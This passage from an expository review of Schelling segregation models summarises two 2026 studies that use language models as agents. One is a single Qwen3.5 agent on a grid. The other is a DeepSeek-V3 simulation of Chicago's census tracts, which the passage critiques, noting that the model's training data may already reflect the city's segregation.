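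In the census data, when tracts passed their tipping point, the growth of their minority population hardly changed, but total growth fell by 10 points in the 1970s and 15 in the 1980s. Builders also put up far fewer new homes there. Much of the adjustment thus came from white households not moving in. This change is neither a swap nor a jump, and a full town with a fixed set of places cannot represent it.

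### One language model among ordinary agents

Some researchers now let language models make the agents' decisions. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is feasible by changing a single agent. Their 20 × 20 board was about 80% full, agents had a threshold preference with τ = 0.7, and discontented agents jumped to random empty squares.

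The special agent could not see its neighbours' types. It received the sentence "Sky is beautiful" from each blue neighbour and "Fire is beautiful" from each red one. The language model had to count each neighbour as similar or different by calling one of two functions. Ordinary code then calculated the share of similar neighbours and moved the agent if necessary, so the language model never decided whether or where to move.

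Blando and colleagues first tried four sizes of Qwen3.5, all small enough to run on a laptop, on four messages of increasing difficulty. Each model played both a blue and a red agent, three times per message.

| Model size (parameters) | Cases always correct, out of 8 | Average time to classify three neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 3 | 7.5 seconds |
| 2 billion | 5 | did not finish |
| 4 billion | 8 | 11.7 seconds |
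| 9 billion | 8 | 15.6 seconds |

In the full simulation, the share of satisfied agents rose from about 65% to nearly 100% within 60 steps, with or without the language model. Twenty runs took 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds, or about two and a half hours, with it.

The unchanged outcome is weak evidence that language models can safely replace the rule. There were around 320 agents, so the special agent's own contentment could change the result by only about 0.3 percentage points, while the estimates allowed a margin of error up to 10 points wide, or 32 agents. The preliminary tests are more informative because they show the smallest models could not reliably carry out even a rule that takes one line of code.

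### A simulated Chicago

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2* (a different Zhang from the author of the swap model), gave language models much more control. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-235B made every agent's decisions on Schelling's grid, and the results were close to those of the original rule. In one test with a threshold of 3/8, all agents were satisfied by step 12. When the prompt also mentioned moving costs and patience, they were not all satisfied until step 18, but the town ended up just as segregated.

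They then simulated Chicago, using 19,235 agents to represent its 2.65 million residents in 781 census tracts. Each agent belonged to one of 241 household types, defined by race, income, family and kind of neighbourhood. They drew on nine published studies to set each type's ideal share of neighbours from its own group and its weights for seven concerns, including schools, safety and housing costs. They used DeepSeek-V3 to decide whether a household was satisfied and, if not, which tract it should move to. The moves were not swaps. Limits on how many households could move, and where, prevented runaway sorting.

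Each run started from the 2010 census with 15% of households moved to random tracts, to test whether the agents would restore the original segregation in 15 steps. The table gives the index of dissimilarity, averaged over five runs.

| Groups | After random moves | After 15 steps | 2010 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 0.716 | 0.782 | 0.835 |
| Hispanic and white | 0.500 | 0.577 | 0.608 |
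| Asian and white | 0.423 | 0.435 | 0.434 |

The agents closed just over half of the black–white gap and about 70% of the Hispanic–white gap. The number of agents moving per step fell from about 1,050 to 250, so the town was stabilizing before either gap had fully closed.

Simpler rules did at least as well as the language model on the black–white index. Schelling's threshold rule with τ = 1/2 reached 0.788 when agents chose the neighbouring tract with the most people like themselves. A rule that scored tracts using the same seven concerns reached 0.839, almost exactly the census value, but it made Asian and white residents too segregated. The language model had the advantage of coming fairly close on all three indices at once.

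Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the set-up in a smaller area of 218 tracts. The black–white index rose by 0.110 in the normal version but fell by 0.033 when race was hidden from the prompt. When they shuffled schools, safety and the other non-racial features among tracts, about 60% of the recovery remained. Without the limits on moving, segregation exceeded the census values. The agents therefore relied mainly on racial information, and the researchers' limits kept segregation near the census values.

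Zhang and colleagues gave each household an ideal own-group share and a weight for schools, yet they present differences in the agents' stated reasons as arising without a hand-coded preference rule. For instance, a white household mentioned having too few white neighbours, while Asian households emphasised schools. These explanations show that DeepSeek-V3 can turn such numbers into plausible decisions, but they don't show that residents of Chicago reason this way.

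Matching the census is also a less demanding test than it looks. Most households began in their actual tracts, and DeepSeek-V3 was trained on text written long after 2010, so its training data may already have included information about which parts of the city are black, white or Hispanic. A harder test would be to predict moves made after its training ended, or the effect of a housing policy before anyone tries it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between a prompted persona's decisions and a real person's remains an open question. Li and colleagues, who ran the altruism experiment with language models, propose measuring that gap directly by putting human participants in the same simulation and comparing their choices with the models' choices.
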